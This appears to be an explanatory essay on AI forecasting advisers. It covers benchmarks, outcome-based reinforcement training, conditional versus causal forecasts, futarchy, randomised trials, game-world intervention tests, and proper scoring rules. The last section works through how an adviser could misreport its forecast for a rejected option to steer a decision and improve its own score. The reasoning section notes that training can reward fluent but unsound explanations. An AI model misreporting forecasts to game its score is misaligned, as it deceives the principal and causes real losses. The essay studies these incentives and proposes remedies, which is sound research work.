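Good forecasters, both human and AI, have repeatedly underestimated how fast AI would improve. Astral Codex Ten's November post says this has happened every year. Its example is a forecast from the summer of 2026 that gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems (famous open problems in mathematics) that year. Metaculus forecasters also gave bots a 15% chance of winning the summer cup, and a bot won. Neither forecast proves much alone, since events with a 15% chance should happen about one time in seven, but repeated errors in the same direction are a concern.

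Some experts think these misses may come from one large mistake. Progress in different AI skills is closely linked, so a forecaster who underestimated the general trend from 2022 to 2026 would miss dozens of questions together, and those misses would be weak evidence about the next four years. Others suspect that the forecasting method is at fault. Good forecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened and adjust slightly for present circumstances. In a field that is changing quickly, past frequency may be the wrong starting point, and people who reason from a broad theory, such as steady gains from larger models, may do better.

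The evidence is mixed on whether specialists forecast better than superforecasters. According to Astral Codex Ten, AI experts have beaten superforecasters at predicting the future of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found specialists and superforecasters about equal overall on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025, but those questions also covered climate, nuclear war and pandemics.

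Telling an AI forecaster to assume rapid progress doesn't fix the problem. Experts at the Institute told the blog that a system given this instruction raises all its AI-related estimates without working out the implications. This weakness could affect ordinary advice. For example, if better coding tools will halve the cost of rebuilding a payment system within a year, the company should perhaps patch it now and rebuild it later. An adviser with an excellent record on elections and oil prices might miss that.

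### One skill or several?

On one view, forecasting is a measurable form of general judgement. Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) describes it as a test of "information retrieval, world modeling, judgment under uncertainty", all of which an adviser needs. The questions range from elections to epidemics, so narrow expertise can't explain a high score. General improvements in reasoning also carry over to forecasting. In the spring round, Metaculus ran two versions of each of eight models, and the version that reasoned more did better for all eight.

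Critics argue that the benchmarks reward a narrower skill, which is researching short, clear questions with plenty of public information. Good Judgment complains that some of ForecastBench's market questions, such as whether Messi will outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, are nothing like the problems its clients bring. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* adds that the questions resolved so far are skewed towards the shortest horizons. Astral Codex Ten reports that about a year earlier AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, the kind that advice depends on.

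Telling the Future (2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen and thinks highly of its system, gives some support to the narrower reading. It argues that hard-to-quantify judgement matters less in forecasting than the forecaster used to believe. Human forecasters often rely on such judgement because full analysis would take too long, whereas an AI system can do a week's research in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. If thorough research explains much of the success, the skill should carry over to advice wherever the relevant facts are written down and the adviser can read them. It should carry over less well where engineers know the facts but haven't written them down, or where the hard part is noticing an option that nobody listed. Dai and colleagues' finding that models did poorly when asked to write informative questions also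 fits this reading.

Forecast scores may also stop distinguishing between advisers. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events, because people have nearly reached the limit that chance places on accuracy. If they are right, the best systems will soon have almost identical scores, but their advice could still differ greatly in quality.

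The two views imply different results for an adviser that moves from public questions to private ones, and a company can test which holds for its own questions. Each week, it could ask the adviser whether the next software release will ship on time, whether downtime will exceed a set number of minutes, and whether a supplier will meet its deadline. These questions have no market price, and the answers depend on internal documents. After a few months, the company could compare the adviser's scores with those of its own engineers and of a simple rule that uses last year's frequencies as forecasts. If an adviser with an outstanding public record can't beat that rule, the company should give the record little weight in deciding about the rebuild.

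## What happens when models are trained on whether their predictions came true?

Developers can use resolved questions to train a model as well as test it. In outcome-based training, a language model forecasts an event, and after the event resolves, the forecast's score becomes the reward used to adjust the model. Nobody has to judge the model's reasoning, so in principle this method can improve a model that already forecasts better than the people training it.

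### One step of training

*Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical version. A model receives a question and news articles published up to a certain date, then writes several separate responses, each with some reasoning and a final probability. A second model, which never sees the forecasts, reads later news and decides whether the event happened. A proper score grades each forecast, and the training algorithm makes responses like those that scored above the question's average more likely and responses like those that scored below it less likely. The researchers don't have to wait for the outcomes because they use past events that resolved after the model's original training data ended and withhold the later news, though some of it can leak through.

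Suppose a model answers one question four times, with forecasts of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and the event happens. If the reward is the negative Brier score, the 80% forecast gets a reward of −(0.8 − 1)² = −0.04 and the 20% forecast gets −0.64. The mean reward is −0.30, and the update depends on how far each reward is from that mean.

| Forecast | Reward if the event happens | Relative to the mean | Relative reward if it does not happen | Average relative reward if the true chance is 40% |
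|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.64 | −0.34 | +0.26 | +0.02 |
| 40% | −0.36 | −0.06 | +0.14 | +0.06 |
| 60% | −0.16 | +0.14 | −0.06 | +0.02 |
| 80% | −0.04 | +0.26 | −0.34 | −0.10 |

If the true chance was 40%, this update moved the model away from it. If the event had not happened, the update would have favoured 20% most. The 40% forecast scores best only on average, never on a single outcome. Its lead over the 60% forecast would reach two standard errors only after about 96 questions like this one.

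One way to reduce this noise is to replace the single outcome with its frequency in similar past cases. Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, trained a small model to estimate a team's chance of winning during American football games. Training failed when they based the reward on who won the game, so they used the share of past games that teams had won from a similar position. The trained model was as well calibrated as the betting market. But this method needs many similar cases, which don't exist for rare decisions such as rebuilding a company's payment system.

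Market prices are another target that is less random than outcomes. The forum essay *we should be scaling rl on forecasting* reports first training models to predict Polymarket prices, then switching to real outcomes after finding that prices introduced "limits and biases". A model that learns to match prices will presumably also learn the market's mistakes.

A developer can also get more forecasts from each event. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had a model forecast the same events on several dates, which turned 1,028 events into 3,965 forecasting tasks. In its tests, training on forecasts from several dates consistently beat training on forecasts from one. Forecasts of the same event let the model practise with different amounts of evidence, but they share one outcome, so a fluke result distorts what the model learns from all of them.

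### How much the training helps

In an early version of the method, *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025) had a model produce pairs of reasoned forecasts, ranked them by the actual outcomes, and trained the model to prefer the better ones. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) then used scores directly as rewards for a model with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). *Future-as-Label* applied a similar method to Qwen3-32B, which has 32 billion parameters. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, August 2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B, which has about 120 billion.

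| Model and test | Training questions | Brier score, before and after | Calibration error, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-billion-parameter model, 1,265 Polymarket questions | 110,000 | 0.215, 0.190 | 0.089, 0.062 |
| Qwen3-32B, 293 Metaculus questions | 5,120 | 0.247, 0.179 | 0.218, 0.104 |
| Qwen3-32B, 500 machine-written questions | 5,120 | 0.243, 0.198 | 0.173, 0.060 |
| GPT-OSS-120B with a log-score reward, 965 machine-written questions | 7,076 | 0.186, 0.165 | 0.110, 0.043 |

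Calibration error is the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so 0.10 means an average gap of ten percentage points. The "after" figures in the first row combine seven forecasts per question, which accounts for some of the improvement.

The trained Qwen3-32B also beat an untrained model from the same family with seven times as many parameters, which scored 0.211 on the Metaculus questions. Taking the median of seven answers from the untrained 32-billion-parameter model gave only 0.239, so training did more than average out random variation. But the untrained model was a weak starting point, since answering 50% to every question scores 0.25. The 14-billion-parameter model scored 0.190, compared with 0.202 for OpenAI's o1, a leading model at the time, but the market price did better still, at 0.151.

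All three papers come from Lightning Rod Labs, which develops this kind of training, so outside tests are especially useful. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) compared several forecasting systems, including the company's Foresight-32B, on ForecastBench questions from late 2025. Foresight-32B scored 1.5 points below a baseline that used market prices and base rates but no language model. The gap could be due to chance, and entries from Cassi and xAI didn't significantly beat the baseline either.

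The value of this training also depends on what kind of error it removes. The August paper divides the improvement in GPT-OSS-120B into three parts: less bias (forecasts that are too high or too low overall), more information about which events will happen, and less random noise. With a Brier reward, lower bias cut the model's error by an estimated 5.8%, and better information cut it by an estimated 3.7%. With a log reward, the estimates were 6.1% and 1.3%. Only 27% of the training events happened, and the trained models gave low probabilities much more often than the original did, so much of the gain may come from learning that most such events don't happen. Learning this would do little for the company with the payment system, because lowering both of its forecasts equally wouldn't change the gap between them.

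Better information could change that gap, and a model may need to learn how to find it. According to *FutureWorld* (2026), researchers in two of the best-known earlier projects collected the evidence before training, so the models never learned to search. Ye and colleagues let GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 106 billion parameters, search a dated archive of news and rewarded it for its resulting forecasts. The percentage of questions on which its top choice was correct rose from 41.6% to 50.5% on one benchmark and from 51.3% to 57.9% on another. On the first, its Brier score, here the sum of squared errors across all possible answers, fell from 0.731 to 0.626. Spreading probability evenly over the answers would have scored 0.771.

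Ye and colleagues split a forecaster's shortfall into an information gap, from evidence it failed to find, and a reporting gap, from misjudging the evidence it had. They measured each gap by swapping which model gathered the evidence and which turned it into probabilities, and found that training had narrowed both gaps. An adviser on the payment system could likewise fail because it never opened the outage logs or because it misread them.

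The company could not easily train a model on its own results. At three resolved questions a week, it would need more than six years to match even the 1,028 events that Ye and colleagues used. It would have to use a model trained on public events and test whether the model's forecasting skill carries over to the company's questions.

### Choosing the reward

Every proper score rewards honest forecasts in expectation, but some may train better forecasters than others. The August paper compared five proper scores as rewards, holding the model, data and number of training steps constant. Training on the Brier score gave the best Brier score, 0.1648, and training on the log score came close at 0.1653. The order reversed when the researchers repeated both runs with three random starting points, at 0.1662 for Brier and 0.1651 for log, so the choice between them made no clear difference to accuracy.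 Log training gave a lower average calibration error, 0.043 against 0.066, although individual runs varied a lot.

More consistently, the Brier-trained models used more information, while the log-trained models varied less when asked the same question again. The company may prefer the steadier log-trained model if it asks only once, but the variation matters less if it can average many answers.

A principal can't assume that training a model with a score focused on probabilities near the principal's flip point will reduce errors there. One of the five rewards, called Beta(8,8), puts most of its weight on errors near 50%. The model trained on it had the worst Brier score of the five, 0.173, and also came last when the researchers graded all five models with Beta(8,8) itself. This was a single run with settings that nobody had tuned for that score, so such a reward might still help.

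A small change to the algorithm can also undo the benefit of a proper score. Many developers use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which in its standard form subtracts the mean reward for each question and then divides by the spread of the rewards. Suppose an event has an 80% chance and the model samples forecasts of 70%, 80% and 90%. Under the Brier reward, subtracting the mean gives these forecasts average rewards of −0.003, +0.007 and −0.003, which correctly favours 80%. Dividing by the spread changes the averages to −0.81, +0.17 and +0.64, which favours 90%. This happens because the rewards are about four times as spread out when the event doesn't happen, so the division greatly reduces the penalty for overconfidence relative to the reward for it.

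*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) demonstrated the effect with simulated events whose true probabilities were known. Standard GRPO drove forecasts to the highest available probability for events with a better than even chance and to the lowest for the rest. Calibration error was 0.24 with the division and 0.002 without it. When a language model was trained to predict the results of gene-editing experiments, the errors were 0.29 with the division and 0.04 without it. Forecasts fell on the correct side of 50% for almost the same share of events either way, so a developer who checked only that share would miss the problem. The company would notice it, because it needs to know whether the rebuild's chance is 45% or 35%, and both would come out as close to zero.

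Removing the division largely fixes this, and the 2026 papers from Lightning Rod Labs and Ye and colleagues all leave it out.

### Reasoning that nobody checks

The absence of a human judge is also the main objection to this method. *Future-as-Label* applies the update to every word of a response, so a good score also makes the reasoning before the forecast more likely, whether or not that reasoning was sound. An adviser that correctly predicts the rebuild's success for the wrong reason would learn to repeat that reason.

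The reasoning can also deteriorate. In 2025 experiments, Turtel and colleagues found responses that switched between English and Chinese mid-sentence or broke off into fragments. They added an automatic grader that deducted reward for gibberish, foreign-language passages and missing explanations, and could add reward for good explanations. The problem became less common but did not disappear. Singh and colleagues also found that ordinary training corrupted their model's reasoning. They solved this by dropping the written reasoning or excluding it from the update, so that only the final probability was adjusted. With the second option, the forecast still followed from the reasoning.

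Fluent reasoning that doesn't support the forecast is harder to notice than gibberish. Xu and colleagues point out that it is especially hard to catch in forecasting, where nobody yet knows the right answer. A principal who relies on the explanation to decide how far to trust a forecast could therefore end up worse off even if the model's forecasts improve.

An older proposal is to supervise the process instead, with people or other models rewarding each step of the reasoning according to whether it is sound. The developer then has some control over how the model reaches its answer and doesn't have to wait for the predicted events. Feedback on each step can also make learning much faster. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that, in the worst cases, the gap between learning from final results alone and learning from feedback at every step is exponential. *FutureWorld*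 describes one developer, UniPat AI, that already trains forecasting agents on live questions by grading their work against a rubric.

Process supervision depends on the theorem's assumption that the feedback on each step is correct. Judges weaker than the model may reward steps that merely look sound, which is the danger Bowkis and colleagues see in training on human approval. Using a language model as the judge doesn't remove the problem. *Future-as-Label* argues that such a judge only re-evaluates the information the forecaster already had, and can pass on its own biases. Resolving a prediction is easier because the resolver has access to the outcome. The resolver in *Future-as-Label* was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fairly small model that could determine the result of an election without being able to predict it.

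This is a strong argument for grading probabilities by outcomes, since no judge of the reasoning could reliably say whether 45% was better than 35%. It is a weaker argument for leaving the reasoning ungraded, because outcomes can't show whether the adviser overlooked a cheaper option or blamed the wrong database, mistakes a competent engineer might spot immediately. Using past events does at least prevent a model from learning to influence the outcomes during training, because they are already settled.

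The two methods can work together, but the 2025 grader could reward explanations for looking good, which may teach an adviser to write persuasively. It would be safer to train the probabilities on outcomes, exclude the reasoning from the update as Singh and colleagues did, and have engineers check the explanation without using their approval in training.

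## How can advice be judged when only one option is tried?

If the company rebuilds its payment system, only the forecast for the rebuild will resolve, at the end of 2027. The recommendation depended on the difference between that forecast and the one for patching the system, so the company can't fully check it. Results from other firms that patched could help estimate the outcome of patching, but those firms may differ from firms that rebuild in ways that also affect their chances of success.

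### A good score for the wrong number

In a hypothetical group of 200 firms with ageing payment systems, half have strong engineering teams. Most of those firms rebuild their systems, while most firms with weak teams patch theirs.

| | Success with a strong team | Success with a weak team | Success among firms that chose it | Success if all 200 firms chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild | 60% (80 firms) | 20% (20 firms) | 52% | 40% |
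| Patch | 70% (20 firms) | 30% (80 firms) | 38% | 50% |

Patching is ten points better for both kinds of firm, yet rebuilding appears 14 points better when the two kinds are combined. This happens because strong teams do well with either option and make up most of the firms that rebuilt. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

The 52% and 38% are correct conditional forecasts, because they give the chance of success among firms that took each option. The 40% and 50% are causal forecasts, which give the chance of success if someone imposed the option on every firm. Conditional forecasts are usually written P(Y | a) and causal forecasts P(Y | do(a)), where Y is the outcome and a is the action. *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap* (Jiang and Wang, 2026) gives an example from negotiation. People often make concessions when they already expect a deal, so a model trained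 on old transcripts could learn that agreement follows concessions without learning whether a concession would make agreement more likely.

A firm choosing between options needs the causal forecast, but the conditional forecast scores better. An adviser that can't tell strong teams from weak ones and always answers 52% for rebuilding and 38% for patching would have an average Brier score of 0.243 on these firms. An adviser that gives the causal figures of 40% and 50% would score 0.257, which is worse. The first adviser would have the better record, but it would tell every firm to rebuild. If meeting the target is worth $4 million to each firm, that advice would appear to gain $560,000 per firm but would actually lose $400,000, before counting the extra cost of rebuilding.

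An adviser told to answer as if the company had simply picked the option is being asked for the right number, but would lose points for giving it.

### The dispute over futarchy

Economists and bloggers have argued about this problem for years in debates over futarchy, a system of government proposed by the economist Robin Hanson. Voters would choose the goals, and the government would use betting markets to choose the policies most likely to achieve them. Traders would bet on the outcome of each option and get their money back if the government chose a different one. An adviser whose conditional forecasts count only when the principal takes the option is in the same position as those traders.

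In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight argues that such markets reveal conditional probabilities, which are the wrong basis for a decision. Anders_H made the same criticism in *Prediction Markets are Confounded* in 2015. Dynomight's example is a pair of markets on Tesla's share price, one that counts only if the board fires Elon Musk and one that counts only if it keeps him. Traders might think a new chief executive would do slightly better, but they might also have heard that the board's chair hates Musk and wants to destroy his wealth. Firing him would suggest that the rumour was true and that she might go on to damage the company. The price conditional on firing him could therefore be low even though firing him would help.

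Letting the market make the decision doesn't necessarily solve this. Dynomight imagines markets on two coins, in which organisers flip the coin with the higher price and refund the bets on the other. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads and a 41% chance of being one that always lands tails. A is the better choice, but traders should pay more for B if they expect to learn which kind of coin it is before the market closes. Someone who pays 90 cents for a contract on B that is worth $1 on heads gains 10 cents if B always lands heads. If B always lands tails, its price collapses, the organisers flip A, and the trader gets a refund. The expected profit is 0.59 × 10 = 5.9 cents.

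Bolton Bailey, a user of the prediction platform Manifold, ran this market. The truth about B was due to come out 24 hours before the market closed. According to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, from the platform's newsletter, traders quickly pushed B up to 90%.

The same thing could happen to the payment company. Suppose a rebuild has an 80% chance of meeting its target if the old code is sound and a 20% chance if it isn't, and the two are equally likely. The causal forecast is 50%. If the adviser knows that the company will inspect the code and rebuild only if it is sound, the best-scoring conditional forecast is 80%. If the company then skipped the inspection because of this figure, it would overestimate its chances by 30 percentage points.

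Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, accepts that the coin prices are badly biased but thinks the problem is avoidable. He calls it decision selection bias and says it arises when new information arrives after traders set prices but before someone decides. He had listed it as a potential problem in slides for an early talk, *Conditional Markets*. He proposes making the decision immediately after the forecast and letting people who know what the decision-maker knows trade in the market. If the date is uncertain, he would run a new market just before each possible decision, with waiting as one of the options. For the company, this means getting a new forecast after the inspection.

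It is less clear how often the bias reverses a decision. Hanson's *Decision Selection Bias* constructs a case in which the market favours keeping a chief executive whom the company should dismiss. He then varies the correlation between the company's value with and without that executive, and concludes that such reversals are rare. The Manifold newsletter similarly argues that real policies, unlike the coins, seldom come with known odds and a scheduled revelation. It also describes a rock-paper-scissors match in which Manifold's traders used a market to choose their moves and won 4–3. That result is not evidence of skill, since random moves would win such a match about half the time.

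Dynomight's strongest reply is that traders know different things, so the final price combines information that no single trader has, even if no news arrives before the decision. Learning that an option won should usually raise a trader's opinion of it, and traders should allow for this when bidding. One commenter on the post answers that traders lose the incentive to overbid once an option is close to winning, because overpriced bets would then go ahead and lose money. On this view, prices for unlikely options are unreliable, but the market may still choose the best option. Dynomight was not persuaded, and nobody in the exchange proved that prices converge on causal forecasts.

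Dynomight also offers a proof that no payout formula can solve the problem as long as the market cancels some bets. In the example of the 200 firms, the 40% causal success rate for rebuilding is the average of 52% for the firms that rebuilt and 28% for the firms that patched, had they rebuilt instead. Nobody observes the 28%. If that figure were actually 60%, the causal rate would be 56% and rebuilding would be the better choice, but the resolved forecasts would look the same. A formula that depends only on what happened therefore can't distinguish an adviser who believes 28% from one who believes 60%.

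Hanson's conditions are easier to meet with one adviser than with a market. The company can give the adviser everything it knows, get both forecasts, and apply its decision rule immediately. Then no information hidden from the adviser affects the choice, so the conditional forecast for the chosen option should match the causal one. This removes the bias from the rebuild forecast, but the patch forecast still never resolves.

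### Letting a coin choose

Random choice removes the difference between the groups. If a coin decided which of the 200 firms rebuilt, each option would get about 50 strong teams and 50 weak ones, and the expected success rates would be the causal ones, 40% and 50%. Forecasts scored on those firms would reward the adviser for causal knowledge. (Random choice also helps against advisers who shade their forecasts to influence the decision.)

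Detecting small effects requires many cases. With 100 firms per option, the standard error of the difference is about seven points, so a ten-point gap could easily be luck. It would take nearly 200 firms per option for that gap to reach two standard errors.

Random choice also means sometimes taking the option that looks worse. To limit the harm, Hanson has suggested rolling two dice before a decision and letting a coin decide only if both show a one, which happens once in 36 rolls on average. Bets would count only in those cases. He later proposed a less harmful version that randomly rejects 5% of the proposals the market has approved. A commenter asked whether bets would still have to be conditional on the rejection being random, and it seems they would. If the market approves 100 proposals and turns down 100, random rejection adds only five to the second group, too few to correct its average,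 so the five are informative only if someone scores them separately. They also show only what happens without a change, so estimates for adopted proposals could still be biased, as Hanson acknowledges.

Traders can forecast the results of a randomised experiment directly. *0.836 Bits of Evidence In Favor of Futarchy* scored markets on two trials that its author ran on himself, one of vitamin D and one of the Pomodoro method of working in timed intervals. The author admits that drawing a conclusion from two results is bad statistical practice.

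A single company can run its own trial on smaller decisions that recur. Each week, the adviser could forecast the chance of an outage if a software release goes to all customers at once and if it goes to a few at a time. The company would then flip a coin to choose between the two plans. If the true chances were 60% and 30%, about 20 releases under each plan would be enough to distinguish them by two standard errors. Within a year, the company would learn whether the adviser can predict how the choice of release plan affects outages. It still couldn't assume that this skill carries over to rebuilding the whole system.

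### Trials of the advice itself

A trial can also randomise who gets the advice instead of which option they take. This tests whether people do better with the adviser, even if nobody can check its individual forecasts. Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) studied such a trial in American higher education in *Discretion in the Loop*. Software flagged students at risk, and specially trained human advisers met them, reviewed their degree plans and suggested what to do. The software was a conventional risk predictor, so the trial provides little evidence about advice from a language model.

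At Georgia State University, 520 students received the programme and 517 received ordinary advising. After four years, the first group had grades 0.16 points higher on average and had earned six more credits. After six years, their graduation rate was 7% higher. But the trial covered eleven institutions, and only Georgia State showed significant gains. Even if the programme had no effect anywhere, at least one of eleven independent trials would show a significant gain on a given measure about 24% of the time. Alternatively, the programme may have worked at Georgia State because of how staff there ran it.

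The trial tested the whole package, so it can't show how much the software contributed. Schechtman and colleagues examined whether the human advisers were using knowledge that the software lacked. The advisers had recorded 5,269 meetings and chosen from a list of 20 interventions, such as correcting a class schedule or referring a student to career counselling. For five of these, which students the advisers chose was related to later results even after accounting for the data available to an algorithm, which suggests that the advisers knew something that wasn't in the data. But Schechtman and colleagues prove that observational data alone can't establish whether the advisers chose the students who would benefit most, for the same reason that a record of rebuilt systems can't show what patching would have done.

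A trial of access therefore shows whether to use an adviser, but not whether its forecasts about each option were right. Testing those forecasts requires an experiment that records them, assigns an option and measures what follows. Such experiments appear to be rare. In October 2026, Jiang and Wang published an audit of 113 works from 1999 to 2026 on models that predict or respond to other agents. They could classify the main evaluation in 106.

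| What the main evaluation tested | Works |
|---|---|
| Recognising what another agent currently thinks or feels | 25 |
| Achieving the system's goal | 40 |
| Predicting what followed actions in recorded data | 32 |
| Measuring a person's response to an assigned action | 9 |

Only two of the nine works in the last row also scored a proper forecast of the response. One tested predictions of how learners would respond to randomly chosen steps in a tutoring program, and the other tested predictions of how a robot's success or failure would affect people's trust in it. Neither used a language model. Jiang and Wang checked every experiment in the 25 works on language models and found none that qualified. They caution that their sample can't show how common such tests are across the field, and they found both qualifying works only through a later, targeted search.

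In one proposed test, a negotiation assistant would record the chance that the other person accepts after a concession and after a restated offer with reasons, and then a coin flip would decide which message to send. The forecasts would have to beat two simpler predictors, one given the conversation but not the chosen message, and one given only each message's average success rate. Beating the first would show that the assistant had learned something about the message's effect, and beating the second would show that it could adapt this to the person. Similarly, a payment adviser should do better than a rule that ignores whether a firm rebuilds or patches, and better than a rule that gives every firm the same forecast for each option.

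More accurate predictions don't guarantee better decisions. In the tutoring study, one model predicted learners' responses better than another, but the teaching policy chosen with the more accurate model earned a lower reward.

### Adjusting for differences between firms

When nobody can randomise, an analyst can compare similar firms. In the example, this means comparing strong teams with other strong teams and weak teams with other weak ones. Patching is ten points better in both comparisons, and weighting the two groups equally recovers the causal 40% and 50%.

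An adviser can do the same by giving a separate forecast for each kind of firm. If it answers 60% or 20% for rebuilding and 70% or 30% for patching, depending on the team, its average Brier score improves to 0.217. The adviser that is right about the effect of each option now also has the best record. Asking for a forecast based on everything that influenced the choice therefore often fixes a misleading average.

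The method gets harder to apply as the number of influences grows. Ten yes-or-no facts about a firm produce 1,024 combinations. An AI system could make a forecast for each one, but few would have enough past cases to check the forecasts. The method also needs firms of each kind that took each option. If every strong team had rebuilt, nobody could observe how strong teams fare with a patch. The method also fails if the important fact is missing from the records. For example, managers may have rebuilt because they trusted a particular engineer, and no database would show that.

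Adjusting for more variables can make the estimate worse. For example, the analyst should adjust for how strong the team was before the decision, but not for how many outages occurred during the project. Patching may help partly by reducing outages, so comparing only firms with equal numbers of outages could hide some of its benefit.

### Replaying the world

In a computer game, unlike in history, researchers can go back to the moment of decision and try the other option. In *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), Lee, Merrill and Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute use Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which civilisations build cities, trade and fight. A forecaster reads a report on the game at turn 60 and predicts what will happen up to 210 turns later. To test a causal forecast, the researchers copy the saved game, change one thing, and let the altered copy run.

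In their first tests, Lee and colleagues changed a civilisation's government to a republic or gave it 500 extra gold. All nine models they compared made small positive average gains, between 0.013 and 0.062, on their measure of forecasting these interventions. They also checked whether Claude Opus 4.5 was reacting only to the conditional wording. Its Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.169 for the ordinary question, 0.165 when the condition changed nothing, and 0.360 when the government changed. The model was evidently responding to the change itself, but it did worse than always answering 50%, which would have scored 0.25. Lee and colleagues describe these tests as demonstrations.

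A larger test gives a clearer and less flattering result. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CivWorldBench*, ran 475 Freeciv worlds and compared eleven language models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. From each suitable saved game they continued an unaltered copy, a repeat of it, a copy with a real change, and a copy with a placebo, meaning a change that should have almost no effect. They compared the predicted effect of each real change with the actual effect:

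Capture = 1 − (total error in the predicted effects) / (total size of the actual effects)

An exact prediction scores 1, and predicting no effect scores 0. If a change adds two cities and the model predicts five, the error is three and the score is 1 − 3/2 = −0.5. In the main setting, nine of the eleven models scored below −0.3, so they would have scored higher by predicting no effect. Most predicted the direction of an effect better than chance but got its size badly wrong. They also changed their forecasts as much for the placebos as for the real changes.

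Chance explains only part of this. Reloading a saved game can alter the random events that follow, so even a forecaster with complete knowledge of the game would score only about 0.39. But chance can't explain scores below zero, because a model can always score zero by predicting no effect. When Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol tools and a manual of the game's rules and past patterns, it scored 0.13. A company might likewise get better causal forecasts by giving its adviser records of how earlier changes affected its systems.

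Models that did well on ordinary forecasts in the game did not consistently do well on interventions. This gap matters for advice, and it is consistent with Astral Codex Ten's report that AI systems from about a year earlier did worse on conditional questions. An adviser that exaggerates effects could say that rebuilding adds 25 points to the chance of success when it adds only ten. If rebuilding costs an extra $600,000, it is worthwhile only if it adds at least 15 points. The company would then rebuild when it should patch, even though the adviser was right that rebuilding was more likely to meet the target.

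The result may not apply outside the game. Freeciv's civilisations follow programmed rules, and Lee and colleagues warn that skill at predicting them may not transfer to worlds with human opponents who adapt. Li and colleagues found that their overall scores tracked real-world forecasting leaderboards more closely than they tracked an index of general ability, but those scores mix several skills, so the correlation doesn't show that the intervention results apply outside the game.

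The company can still use the placebo test by asking for the rebuild forecast twice and changing only an irrelevant detail the second time, such as the project's name or the floor where the engineers sit. If the forecast moves by ten points, a ten-point difference between the rebuild and patch forecasts is not a reason to choose either option.

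## Does scoring push an adviser towards decisions with easily predicted results?

Under a proper score, honest forecasting is the adviser's best strategy only if the forecast doesn't affect which event the company scores. Advice does affect this, because the company reads a forecast for each of two options, uses them to choose one, and scores only the forecast for that option. An adviser that wants a good score can therefore give a misleading forecast for the option whose result is harder to predict, so that the company chooses the other one. It has this incentive even if it doesn't care whether the company rebuilds.

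### A lie that never resolves

Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, retells an example that the computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm published in 2010. It has the same numbers as the payment system, with a 50% chance of success for one option and 25% for the other. If the adviser reports both figures honestly, the company rebuilds, and the adviser's expected log score is

0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.5 ln 0.5 = −0.69

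If it reports 20% for rebuilding and an honest 25% for patching, the company patches, and the expected score rises to

0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75 = −0.56

The false 20% never resolves, so it doesn't hurt the adviser's score. Any figure below 40% would also have made the patch look like the better choice, because rebuilding costs $600,000 more. The company loses $400,000 in expected value, while the adviser adds an honest forecast for the patch to their track record.

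The Brier score, where lower is better, creates the same incentive. An honest forecast of p has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for rebuilding and 0.1875 for patching. Steering the decision towards patching therefore improves the adviser's expected score by 0.0625, which is 25 times as much as lowering an honest forecast from 25% to 20% would worsen it.

The adviser's interests don't always conflict with the company's. If rebuilding has the better chance, r, and patching the worse one, s, the adviser's expected Brier score is worse for rebuilding by

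r(1 − r) − s(1 − s) = (r − s)(1 − r − s)

An adviser expects a better score from the option less likely to succeed only when the two options' chances of success add up to less than 100%. With chances of 90% and 60%, the adviser and the company both prefer the 90% option. With chances of 50% and 2%, the adviser expects a much better score if the company picks the 2% option, which will almost certainly fail. The danger is therefore greatest when every option is unlikely to succeed, as in ambitious research or the rescue of a failing business.

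### Why another ordinary score won't help

Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric score removes this incentive for a single adviser if the principal always takes the option with the best forecast and sees only that option's outcome. A symmetric score, such as the Brier or log score, treats all outcomes alike, whether or not the principal wanted them. The theorem holds even under a weak standard for success, which lets a lie about a rejected option go unpunished as long as the adviser can't gain by lying and would lose by misstating the chances of the option taken.

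For a yes-or-no target, the expected reward for an honest forecast under any strictly proper score is a convex function of the probability. If the score is also symmetric, this reward is lowest at 50%, so the adviser's expected reward is lower for an option with an even chance of success than for one with a 25% chance.

The simplest fix is to reward good outcomes as well as accurate forecasts. *Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (Chen and Kash, 2011) gives a score that Othman and Sandholm devised for this purpose. If the adviser forecasts a probability q that the chosen option will meet the target, it receives 2q − q² when the target is met and −q² when it is missed. This is the negative Brier score plus one point for success. An adviser that honestly reports its probability p expects a score of p², which is 0.25 for rebuilding and 0.0625 for patching, so it no longer gains by steering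 the company to the patch.

Chen and Kash extend the method to principals who value several outcomes differently. The company needs this version because it also cares about the extra cost of rebuilding. In millions of dollars, the expected net value is 0.5 × 4 − 0.6 = 1.4 for rebuilding and 0.25 × 4 = 1 for patching. The adviser's expected score is the square of the chosen option's expected net value.

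Oesterheld and Conitzer proposed a more direct scheme in 2020, which Hudson summarises. The expert chooses the action and receives a share of the resulting value. With a 1% share, the payment adviser would expect $14,000 from rebuilding and $10,000 from patching, so it would choose to rebuild.

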